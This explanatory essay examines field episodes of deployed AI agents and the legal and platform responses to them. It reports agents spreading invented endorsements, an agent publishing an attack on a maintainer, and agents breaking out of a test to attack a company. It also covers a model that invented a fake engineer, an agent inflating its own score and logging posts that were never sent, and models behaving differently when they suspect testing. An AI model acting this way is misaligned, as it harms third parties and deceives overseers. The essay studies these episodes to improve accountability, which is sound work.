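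There appears to be no published re-run. The nearest experiment is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook with an identical schedule of tasks. One experiment varied only the persona file, another only the model, and a third only the operating instructions. Any test of MJ Rathbun's persona file needs this kind of comparison, but the study had very few agents for each configuration, and Moltbook has no maintainer who can close an agent's pull request.

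The researchers also stopped the agents from editing their persona files, citing the suspected drift in Shambaugh's case. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the study can't show whether such drift happens. To test that, researchers would have to let agents edit their files for several weeks and save a copy after every change.

Researchers reproducing the MJ Rathbun episode would also have to disguise it, because a newer model might recognise the story and behave well for that reason. Wang, Alam and colleagues gave three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models named the right one in only 12 of 108 cases, but the MJ Rathbun episode is better known than most of those incidents.

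The number of runs needed would depend on how rare the behaviour is. If no attack occurs in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96. Thirty runs without an attack would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 11 per cent. Lowering the limit below 1 per cent would take about 380 attack-free runs, and lowering it below 1 in 10,000 would take more than 38,000.

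Measuring how often agents attack on their own after a rejection would help to settle whether an operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator in 100 would order an attack after a rejection and that the agent would always obey. Out of 10,000 rejections, operators would order 100 attacks. If agents attacked on their own after 5 per cent of the other 9,900 rejections, they would start 495, and there would be an 83 per cent chance that an attack like the one on Shambaugh was the agent's own doing. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, they would start about ten, and the chance would be 9 per cent. Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 in favour of an agent acting alone would correspond, on these assumptions, to a rate of just under 4 per cent.

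## What do field episodes show that controlled studies miss?

Controlled studies cover only situations that somebody thought to test, and few researchers would have tested unwelcome thank-you letters before Rob Pike complained about one. The field episodes suggest five possibilities worth testing: false claims can grow over weeks, contact can itself be the harm, effects can continue after the agent stops, inattentive operators can be part of the cause, and an agent's incompetence can hide how much it attempted. Controlled studies have already reproduced much of how false claims spread, and they can record failed attempts better than any field episode does. Unwelcome contact, lasting effects and inattentive operators are harder to study because they depend on people whom researchers usually simulate or leave out.

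### False claims that grow

The claim about Heifer International grew even less accurate than "deploying globally". According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents eventually told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million possible beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90 per cent. The agents had also saved a note in memory to include the supposed endorsement in every future outreach message.

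Kozobarich, who follows the Village's daily runs as an outside observer, thinks the way agents store their memories encourages this. An agent that doubts something during a session can check its log of recent actions. After it has condensed its notes a few times, they often still contain the conclusion but not the doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 described this: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

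Other agents then build on the conclusion, and a correction from a person doesn't always help. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience and pointed to their logs, which proved only that they had searched. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a subtler case in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Binksmith told the agents that the software bugs they kept reporting were mostly their own mistakes, and Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to check. The volunteer couldn't reproduce the bugs. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved them through its own careful testing, and didn't mention Binksmith.

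Controlled studies can also find agents adopting false beliefs from one another. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents tested were highly prone to shared false memories, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects. According to Kozobarich, other agents argued for a falsehood about a checkable fact, and the researchers then tested whether the agent had adopted it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) follows a claim as agents discuss it, store it and publish material that others later find by searching.

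In both studies the falsehood came from outside, but nobody planted the claim about Heifer, which began when Sonnet 4.5 misread a real refusal. Each time the claim changed, it became more useful to the senders. Researchers could test this too, by giving agents a polite refusal and a reason to persuade people and letting them run for weeks, but they would need to know that a refusal is a good starting point. Tekofsky's account of the emails came out in November 2025, about three months before the first of the two papers.

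More time and more agents don't always make matters worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent weeks convinced that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a manifesto in which it logged the "irrefutable proof". In June 2026 the staff asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), they changed its mind in an afternoon, and it ran some basic network tests and withdrew the theory. One success and several failures in the same chat room aren't enough to tell when a group of agents corrects a false belief and when it adopts one, but a controlled study could test this.

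### A polite letter as a harm

A human or model rater using the usual checklist would probably have passed Opus 4.5's letter to Pike, because he objected to receiving it at all.

Counting unsolicited letters, as ROGUE-AI does, wouldn't show how many recipients mind. Danjou welcomed his. A language model playing Pike would have to guess at his anger about the AI industry, which the letter didn't mention. Only real recipients can say how they felt about the letters, and no controlled study seems to have asked them.

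Field episodes also show that rules against contacting strangers can make agents less effective, which a test that counted only unwanted emails would miss. When the Village's agents later raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they had rules against writing to strangers and were hesitant to open social media accounts. Kozobarich found that they put more effort into official donation links and public receipts than into reaching possible donors. A May 2026 post in the AI Village newsletter, probably about the same campaign, was titled "More capable AI, less money raised".

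### Effects after the agent stops

Most controlled runs end when the agent's session ends. Shambaugh was still correcting newspapers after MJ Rathbun had apologised, and journalists, commenters and a copy on a wiki kept the episode going.

*Agents of Chaos* let one of its agents, Ash, post on the real Moltbook, and this led to a reaction that a sealed test would have missed. A researcher had asked Ash to keep an invented password secret and to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email program after she had approved this twice. It then wrote about the incident on Moltbook. Shapira and colleagues learned from acquaintances outside the laboratory that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting the password without authorisation. The accusation was wrong, since the researcher had requested the deletion and the email was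 still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The team had not planned to study how other agents would interpret the post, and found out because real accounts could read it.

A controlled study could test part of the aftermath, such as Shambaugh's impression that people who saw the agent's post first were more likely to side with it. Researchers could write a similar attack on an invented maintainer, show half the volunteers the attack first and the other half the maintainer's reply first, and compare what they believe. Nobody appears to have done this. But such a study wouldn't have turned up Ars Technica's invented quotations, which few people would think to include in an experiment.

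### Operators who aren't watching

Careless operators are hard to observe in controlled studies because the operator is usually a few lines of text that the researchers wrote, and the researchers are watching. In the *Agents of Chaos* laboratory, people restarted failed jobs and told agents to check their mail, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask.

Researchers could test the effect of such an operator by giving the same agent the same rejected pull request many times, with an operator who replies "you respond, dont ask me" in half the runs and one who asks to see a draft in the other half. But that wouldn't show how many real operators behave in the first way. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on a platform for long simulations with many agents, gives a reason to expect that many do. At the speed agents are meant to work, checking everything by hand uses up the time they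 save, and with very large numbers of agents it is impossible. On that view, MJ Rathbun's operator was an extreme case of what most operators will want.

The field evidence that inattention causes harm is only suggestive. Sage now approves its agents' messages to strangers beforehand, but comparing the Village before and after that change wouldn't isolate the effect of approval, because the models and the working hours changed too. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a study of failures in a working system of agents that delegate tasks to one another, likewise cautions against reading its own before-and-after figures as effect sizes.

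People who notice a mistake also have to correct it in a way the agents accept. In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had had a technical fault. A staff member explained the fault the next day. Kozobarich reports that the agents acknowledged the explanation but kept their verdict, and that one recorded in its memory that the agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

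### Clumsiness that hides the attempt

The Village's email campaigns looked tiny when judged by complaints, because most of the roughly 300 messages the agents tried to send never arrived. Tekofsky mentions that the agents may also have looked more harmless than they were because they had to click through Gmail. An agent that struggles with a web page might do well if software connected it directly to the mail system.

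Controlled studies have the advantage here, provided that researchers keep the logs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that check only the outcome from those in which somebody also analyses what the agent did along the way. An outcome-only test of the charity emails would have missed what the charities missed. Outcomes can also make an agent look less willing to stop than it was. In one of the incidents that Bouke examined, the agent tried to stop, but the scaffold didn't act on the request.

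Field episodes suggest that evidence from older models may understate how much newer ones will affect outsiders. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.5 works at nearly double the pace of Sonnet 3.7 because its actions are more reliable. A goal that led to few complaints with the models of early 2025 could lead to many with their successors, even if the newer models are no more inclined to contact strangers.

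### One agent, one history

These findings rest on a small number of cases. Tekofsky writes that another run of the Village, or a different environment, might have produced entirely different results.

Her main concern is that the Village has one copy of each model, with one memory. During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded several errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misplaced click would also be a bug. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would develop the same habit. The agents also affect one another. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Claude agents adopt Gemini's belief that the environment was broken until they stopped trying some tasks, so Claude's poor results in those weeks may be partly due to Gemini's influence.

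Sage has compared agents in a few different setups. In its gaming competition, agents that could see each other's choices copied the successful ones, while agents without the shared chat stuck with the first game they found. Single agents given a Village goal were usually about as effective as the whole group. Binksmith adds that a second Opus 4.5, running for four months on a scaffold built around Claude Code, seemed roughly as competent as the first. These comparisons are useful for judging how well agents perform, but they don't test how truthfully agents write to strangers.

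The agents' independence is also uncertain, even outside the MJ Rathbun case. While viewers could write in the Village's chat, some sent the agents on random errands or trolled them. After Sage closed the chat, people and other agents could still email them. Binksmith says the agents came up with their own strategies from then on, then corrects this to "probably".

Some field episodes hardly count as field evidence, since Project Vend's wholesaler was Andon Labs and many of the Village's customers already followed the project. Of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, one came from a deployment, and the rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training.

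The published stories are also selective. Binksmith says that the staff can publish only a fraction of what happens in the Village and don't notice a good deal of it. Outsiders also choose the entertaining parts. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their own article as far from rigorous, and it covers the two most theatrical agents. Readers of such posts learn much more about Gemini's manifestos than about the agents' routine work.

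*Agent Mesh* offers the best defence of evidence from field episodes. Some failures appear only when a system is in real use, and engineers have long drawn testable conclusions from recorded failures without a comparison group. The paper cites an earlier study of 198 such failures. By this standard, an episode can support a claim about what went wrong and how, but not about how much any one factor contributed. The Village's records show the route the Heifer claim took, but not whether Opus 4.1 would have told the truth without Sonnet 4.5's report.

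### Agents that believe they are in a simulation

Field episodes should show how agents really behave because the agents are acting in the real world, but this advantage became doubtful late in 2025. Early in the year, Village agents had occasionally mistaken themselves for humans and planned to attend their own events. By December, they more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. On New Year's Eve, Gemini 3 Pro had the correct date but thought it was in a simulation, reasoning, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

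Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that Gemini 3 Pro finds it hard to accept that time has passed since its training data ended. Mythos 5 made the same mistake about the clocks in Anthropic's test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by the training programme MATS and the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which models could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could but overestimated the chance that they were being tested. Nadeau argues in *AI pulls back the curtain* that recent models have learned a general scepticism about fake inputs and apply it without prompting. They sometimes work out that somebody wants to see how they would act in the real world. A model with that habit will sometimes mistake real inputs for fake ones.

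In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes an experiment in which a model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. An agent that suspects a test may therefore behave better than it otherwise would, and may look safer in the Village than it is.

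The summer's accidents suggest the opposite. Mythos 5 kept attacking because it had decided that its targets weren't real. These results are compatible, since an agent may be careful if it thinks someone is grading it and careless if it thinks the people it meets aren't real. Which effect is stronger seems to differ between models. Bouke notes that Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, while Opus 4.7 continued after reaching the same conclusion.

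It is hard to tell how many Village agents held this belief, or when. Kozobarich and Horwitz think a smaller model may be writing the summaries that viewers see in place of Gemini's own reasoning. Some of the summaries began with a reminder that the user wanted "it to be Gemini 2.5 today". So a remark about a simulation could come from the summariser rather than Gemini. None of the accounts of the charity emails reports whether the agents thought the charities existed. If some agents didn't, the episode is weaker evidence of how an agent treats people it knows to be real.

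### Did the Village predict the attack on Hugging Face?

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack. Sage then compared the report with its own observations in a post that AI Digest lists as "AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident". Sage argued that many of the surprises had been visible in the Village for some time and that outsiders could have predicted much of what happened.

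The Village had 27 agents, each on a different model, with open internet access, a shared chat and the providers' hacking safeguards switched on. OpenAI had about 1,200 copies of two models, which mostly worked alone and were supposed to have no internet access and no way to talk to each other. Because the set-ups were so different, a close match between them would be impressive.

Posts in the newsletter's archive are dated, so readers can check which of the matching observations were published before the attack began on 11 July.

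| What OpenAI's agents did | What Sage had seen in the Village | In print before 11 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Organised themselves around a leader | o3 repeatedly put itself in charge | Yes, November 2025 |
| Accepted doubtful goals from other agents | Every agent believed o3's invented contact list | Yes, February 2026 |
| Left their assigned task for a shared project | GPT-5 and o3 abandoned goals for spreadsheets | Yes, February 2026 |
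| Gamed a scored task | Agents won chess games by using a chess program | Yes, February 2026 |
| Resolved a conflict between goals in an unintended way | Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur | Probably, March 2026 |
| Reasoned about how the scoring worked | Agents did the same during a summer goal of maximising a score | No newsletter post |
| Broke the rules when the task was impossible | Not seen | No |
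| Put the group's interest above the assigned task | Not seen | No |

So Sage had published examples of several of the behaviours involved, in some cases months ahead. But it presented them as separate oddities and, judging by the post titles in its archive, did not forecast that agents would break out of a test and attack a company. In August it started from OpenAI's list and looked for matches in more than a year of transcripts, enough material that a match for almost any behaviour is likely to turn up. Sage acknowledges the benefit of hindsight and makes the more modest claim that its staff were less surprised than most people. That may be true, but nobody can check it without a forecast written in advance.

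Several of the matches would also have been of little use for predicting an attack. Agents that work together often divide up the work, acquire a leader and get in each other's way, whether they are attacking a company or organising a park clean-up, so seeing this in the Village is only weak evidence that an attack is likely.

The row about impossible tasks is the most important. Bouke reports that OpenAI attributes the attack to impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and their messages to each other. Sage says that it has given its agents goals they couldn't achieve, such as reducing global poverty, and that none of them went out of bounds. It says this is because nobody rewards Village agents for success. That could be right, but it means the Village's results were misleading about one of the main causes. Sage's claim that no agents went out of bounds is also generous,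 since the Claude agents began telling charities about endorsements that didn't exist in order to promote their work on the poverty goal.

Bouke found that in all seven incidents involving several agents, the agents improvised a shared channel that the environment hadn't been meant to provide. This is another important part of the attack that the Village could not have shown, because its agents have a chat room from the first day.

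Sage could turn its impression into evidence with little effort. Before each new goal, its staff could publish dated predictions of what the agents will do, and later count both the correct and the incorrect ones.

### Studies that would combine the two

The Village's evidence about the emails and other behavior would improve most if researchers ran several copies of an agent from the same memory file. For example, they could let ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro continue separately, each with its own simulated colleagues. If nearly all of them became convinced that their computers were hostile, the habit would come from the model or that memory. If only one did, it would be an accident of that agent's history. Ten copies would be too few to rule out a rare habit.

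Based on the Village's costs in June 2026, running ten copies of each of five models for a month would cost about $33,000, which isn't prohibitive.

Long simulations are already possible. Fortune (2026) describes five 15-day societies that Emergence AI, a company selling AI agents to businesses, ran on its Emergence World platform. The society of Claude agents was stable and had no crime, while the Grok society recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. But each model had only one run, the same problem as in the Village, and a second Grok society might have lasted all 15 days. *Emergence World* leaves open whether an agent's early behaviour can predict its long-term course, and argues that nobody can confidently apply test results to deployed agents until researchers understand how short tests differ from long runs.

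Full logs from real deployments would also help. Shapira and colleagues put their complete chat logs online, and Sage has opened the Village's transcripts to researchers and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study them. Researchers could use these to compare how often an agent's messages to strangers were accurate in sessions where it mentioned a simulation and in sessions where it didn't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes routinely counting the tasks that deployed agents attempted, declined, passed to a person, corrected, reversed or abandoned. Sage's approval tool already collects something similar, because an agent has to name the recipient and submit the text before it may write to a stranger. The refused requests show what the agents would have sent.

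The remaining gap is how recipients react. Researchers could recruit a few hundred programmers, charity workers and journalists who agree to receive some messages from AI agents over a year, without being told when they would come or what they would be about. Some of the agents, chosen at random, would need a person's approval for each message. A week after each message, the researchers could ask the recipient how much time it had taken, whether they had believed it and whether they had wanted it. This would be much closer to ordinary life than asking volunteers to rate test letters, and nobody would hear from an agent without having agreed to it. But Pike would probably have refused to sign up, so the results would leave out the people most likely to be angry.

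## Who answers to the people affected, and what has changed?

The letter Rob Pike received included the AI Village's web address, so anybody could find out who had given the agents their goal. A month after the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, he still didn't know who had run it. Most of what an affected person can do about an agent depends on knowing who operates it.

### What a target can do now

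People affected by an agent first have to find its operator. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he would have to subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the agent's account, then subpoena Google for the owner of that address, and that he still might not find the operator. In the United States, a private person generally needs a lawsuit to get a subpoena, which is an order to hand over records. A person can sue an unnamed defendant, but many courts protect anonymous speech by first checking that the claim has merit, so someone whom an agent has embarrassed without breaking any law can't get the records this way.

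An operator can stop an agent at once, and Sage changed its agents' instructions after Pike complained. But MJ Rathbun kept submitting code for days after the attack, and Shambaugh had no operator to ask to stop it. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and its rented server. That stopped the agent, but it probably also destroyed the session logs that could have shown whether anyone ordered the attack. The persona file is public, so anybody could start a similar agent under another name.

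Removing a text can also conflict with keeping evidence. The attack was still online in March and open to search engines, according to Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* (2026). GitHub could have taken it down, but American law generally shields a host from liability for what its users post, so a target can ask for removal but can rarely force it. Shambaugh wanted the record kept, and The Decoder reports that he asked GitHub to leave the agent's account up. People in the European Union can also ask a search engine to drop a result that appears under their name, which is one of the few remedies that doesn't require finding the author.

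Damages are the hardest to get, because the target needs a named defendant, a measurable loss and a law that someone has broken. Shambaugh also told Weiss that if it takes a couple of years to bring one person to court, the legal system can't keep up with agents that act quickly and in large numbers.

### When nobody wrote the text or chose the target

AI agents have no legal duties of their own, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. A victim therefore has to bring a claim against a person or organisation, and many of these claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended.

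In American defamation law, a private person has to show at least that the defendant carelessly published a false and damaging statement of fact. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. MJ Rathbun's operator says they didn't read the post before it went out. That would help them argue that they didn't know it was false, but it would help less against a claim of carelessness, because they had told the agent to blog without asking.

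Shambaugh would probably lose a libel suit for a different reason. He told Weiss that the post wasn't libellous, because its untrue parts did no serious damage and some of the damaging parts were technically true. For example, he had rejected a contributor because it was an AI agent, which would reflect badly on him only if the contributor were a person. The AI Village's claims about Heifer International were false, but saying that a charity has adopted a useful tool hardly defames it.

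Suing the model's developer is also difficult. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely connected with embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A lawsuit over an attack on a public blog could turn out differently, since some readers took MJ Rathbun's side.

The law on unsolicited email offers even less. The American CAN-SPAM Act covers commercial messages and allows them if they include accurate sender information and a way to opt out. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce it, but recipients can't sue under it. European rules generally require businesses to get consent before sending marketing email to individuals, but a thank-you letter to a programmer isn't marketing, whether a person or an agent writes it.

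Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious. The rule would have mattered to the applicants in San Francisco who thought Luna was a person if they had been in Europe. Nair (2026) found no enforcement action over agents' behaviour in the rule's first five weeks. By then, the US Federal Trade Commission had brought 20 cases involving AI and recovered $51 million, but these concerned misleading marketing rather than what agents did on their own.

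Computer misuse law is hard to apply when no person intended the harm. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that they knew they had no permission. Nobody at Anthropic chose the three organisations that Claude broke into or knew about the intrusions at the time, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. The American act also lets victims sue, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software. That leaves an ordinary negligence claim, which would depend on whether Anthropic took reasonable care to keep its tests off the internet.

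The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to close this gap. Lawmakers could impose legal duties on the agents themselves, or people could say that an agent has broken a law whenever a human who did the same thing would have. Under the second approach, Opus 4.7's written conclusion that its target was real might count as knowledge. Either approach would make it easier to judge whether an agent behaved lawfully, but wouldn't help Hugging Face pay for its forensic specialists, because an agent has no money.

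Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new claim. The victim still has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness led to the harm, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

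The published episodes weaken that last argument. An article presented by the Institute for Law & AI proposes that, when agents cause personal injury, courts should use clear rules that favour the injured person to decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and leave detailed inquiry to the later questions of carelessness and cause. Shambaugh suffered no such injury, but the same reasoning about foreseeability applies to him. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun's operator could say that no agent was known to have done such a thing, but this defence will be much harder to make for the next operator who tells an agent never to back down and to publish without asking.

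### The operator's share and the developer's

OpenAI and Anthropic each developed the models and operated the agents in their own test accidents, so neither could blame a careless customer. Anthropic, however, shared the work with the testing company Irregular.

In the AISI test, the tester and the developer were separate organizations. AISI left the network open and gave incomplete instructions, while Anthropic had trained the model that kept finding bad reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. AISI's mistakes seem more serious, since a closed network would have protected the maintainer however the model reasoned.

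Outsiders don't know which developer to ask about MJ Rathbun, because the operator switched between several companies' models. Srinivasan argues that the new liability rules assume a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user, and that policymakers should require records for tracing harm through several agents. Such records matter even when the operator is known. In the AI Village, Opus 4.1 sent charities a false claim that had begun with Sonnet 4.5. In a group chat with models from several companies, the agent that invents a claim and the one that sends it could easily have different developers.

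Developers publish rules about how their models should treat people who aren't principals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to keep caring about these people's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing its interests. The constitution also rules out harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf, and it sets a higher standard for what Claude does without instructions. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell agents to stay within the scope agreed with their principals and to consider side effects those principals might not want.

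Mythos 5 plainly broke Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties when it invented an engineer, "Lena Brandt". The letter to Pike is a harder case because it was truthful and polite, and neither document clearly gives strangers a right to be left alone. The rules also describe what developers aim for in training, and a person like Demir cannot enforce them.

### Did Sage's agents stop writing to strangers?

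Sage first told its agents not to send unsolicited messages and later required staff approval for them. It doesn't appear to have published counts of such messages before and after these changes. The agents were reluctant to approach possible donors in their 2026 fundraising campaign, which suggests that the rule had some effect on email.

The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) describes a less reassuring case from September. Machines run the site and an AI model wrote the article, so its findings need checking against the Village's records, which it cites as a source. According to the article, DeepSeek-V3.2's job was to build relationships with the maintainers of three open-source projects, including PyTensor, by posting technical comments on the projects' issue trackers, the public lists of bugs and requests.

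On 17 September the agent raised its own score for "relationship quality" from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours. No outsider replied to it in that time. It counted in its favour seven comments that two other accounts had posted at least nine hours before its own. A day earlier it had announced a post to another project, but the script it had run printed "EXECUTING NOW" and never contacted GitHub. The agent later lowered its score to about 30.

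The agent's logs recorded three comments as posted on GitHub, but all three links now return errors. The Stochastic Parrot couldn't establish who had removed the comments or why. If Sage's staff approved them, the agent followed the rule and the maintainers still received messages they hadn't asked for. If nobody approved them, the rule failed. Either way, a ban on unsolicited email does little good if the agents can write to the same kind of people on GitHub.

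### What maintainers changed

Matplotlib's rule is now stricter than before the attack. In November 2025, the rule was meant for people who paste from chatbots. It told contributors not to post a chatbot's output as comments and to make sure they understood any code that AI had helped them write. Matplotlib's current *Contributing guide* forbids bots and agents from interacting directly with the project, whether by opening issues, proposing code or commenting. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't have solved themselves, and a form asks them to disclose how they used it. The project closes AI-generated proposals for its beginners' issues and may ban offenders or report them to GitHub.

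The guide gives two reasons, the project's health and its core developers' limited time. Shambaugh adds that teaching effort is wasted on an agent that won't stay, whereas a rejected human beginner can learn from the reviewer's comments and one day become a maintainer.

Other projects have different rules. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* allows any tool as long as a person reads everything before asking others to review it, and makes that person fully accountable. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to be able to explain both their own code and the existing code around it, and bars them from having AI generate their comments automatically. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans contributions by agents as a security risk, but suggests that maintainers respond to a suspected violation with a standard message asking for changes or human review. The Carpentries had received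 one of the Village's Christmas thank-you notes.

Erbosoft's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* restricts a small project's contributors to "identifiable human participants". This is the only rule here that addresses Shambaugh's problem of not knowing whom to hold responsible, but it also excludes people with good reasons to contribute under a pseudonym.

GitHub has given maintainers more control over who can open pull requests and issues. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced options to turn off pull requests or limit them to a project's collaborators. GitHub had almost certainly planned these options before Shambaugh's first post, since the announcement came only a day later. In June, GitHub let projects cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub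 Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). Later that month, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced a setting that lets only collaborators open issues.

heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* criticises GitHub for playing down the part AI plays in the problem. GitHub's head of open-source strategy wrote that maintainers have always had to deal with noise, and heise notes that GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is among the industry's biggest promoters of AI. Some projects had already taken their own measures. The data-transfer tool curl ended its programme of rewards for security reports after too many AI-generated ones, and the terminal program Ghostty accepts pull requests only by invitation.

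None of these sources gives before-and-after figures, so it's unclear how well the measures work. Written rules do nothing against an agent that doesn't read them, and MJ Rathbun promised to read projects' policies only after the attack. GitHub's settings apply to every account, so they shut out people too. Matplotlib can't limit pull requests to collaborators without giving up the beginners' issues that its rule is meant to protect. The same setting on myNetwork would have kept out Mythos 5's malware, but it would also have kept out outside helpers like Demir, who exposed the attack.

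### Shambaugh's proposals

Shambaugh wants agents to identify themselves, each agent to be traceable to its owner, operators to be liable, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. The table applies each proposal to three of the episodes.

| Proposal | Letter to Pike | Attack on Shambaugh | Fake colleagues in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents identify themselves | No change, the letter did | No change, the agent's website did | Demir would have known, if the agent had obeyed |
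| Each agent has a traceable owner | No change, the letter named the Village | Shambaugh would have known whom to contact | Demir would have known sooner who was responsible |
| Operators are liable | Almost nothing to claim | Possible, but the post may not have been unlawful | Little to claim beyond lost time |
| Platforms enforce the rules | Little, the letter broke no clear rule | GitHub could have suspended the account within hours | GitHub could have stopped the first account before the second appeared |

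Traceability would have helped Shambaugh most. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call a link between an AI's actions and a human "thin" identity. They distinguish it from "thick" identity, which concerns the agent as a lasting entity in its own right and is harder to establish because agents can copy, split and merge. A victim who wants an apology or compensation needs only thin identity, but even that is missing at present. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, drawing on a workshop, reports that current login and logging systems assume an identifiable human behind every action.

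Requiring every agent to have a known owner would take away some people's privacy. A whistleblower or a dissident may have good reasons to run an agent anonymously. An AI Frontiers article written after another workshop suggests pseudonymous identifiers for agents. These could work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without showing a name to everyone on the road. Owners would still have no protection from a government that controls the register.

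Shambaugh concedes that the big companies' safety measures can't reach models that people run on their own computers. He told Weiss that because the software behind MJ Rathbun is open source, no central organisation can impose limits on a bad actor. An operator could also remove any label that the software adds. But unless the operator publishes from their own server, the agent still needs an account somewhere to reach other people, and GitHub can suspend an account whatever model is behind it. Duties for platforms are therefore harder to evade than rules for developers.

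The most awkward objection is that a person can have a chatbot write the same attack and post it by hand. Whether a person or an agent posted it matters a great deal to a rule that applies only to agents, though Shambaugh plays down the distinction. A platform would first have to prove that the author was an agent, and operators would have a reason to pass their agents off as people. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise because it openly described itself as an agent, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky. Matplotlib's ban also gives operators a reason to disguise their agents, since an agent that hid what it was might have got a review.

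Two bills in the US Congress address parts of this. According to Nair, the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, set up inventories of agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. Such logs would help a victim only if a court or regulator could obtain them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and accept duties of care over data, privacy and security. Those duties protect the agents' users, and the bill would also require certain platforms to give users' agents access.

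A platform could look at how an account behaves instead of trying to decide who wrote a post. GitHub's records showed that MJ Rathbun's account was active around the clock. GitHub could ask any account with that pattern for a verified contact, which it would disclose only under a court order. The rule would not affect most anonymous people, but operators could evade it by pausing their agents at night.
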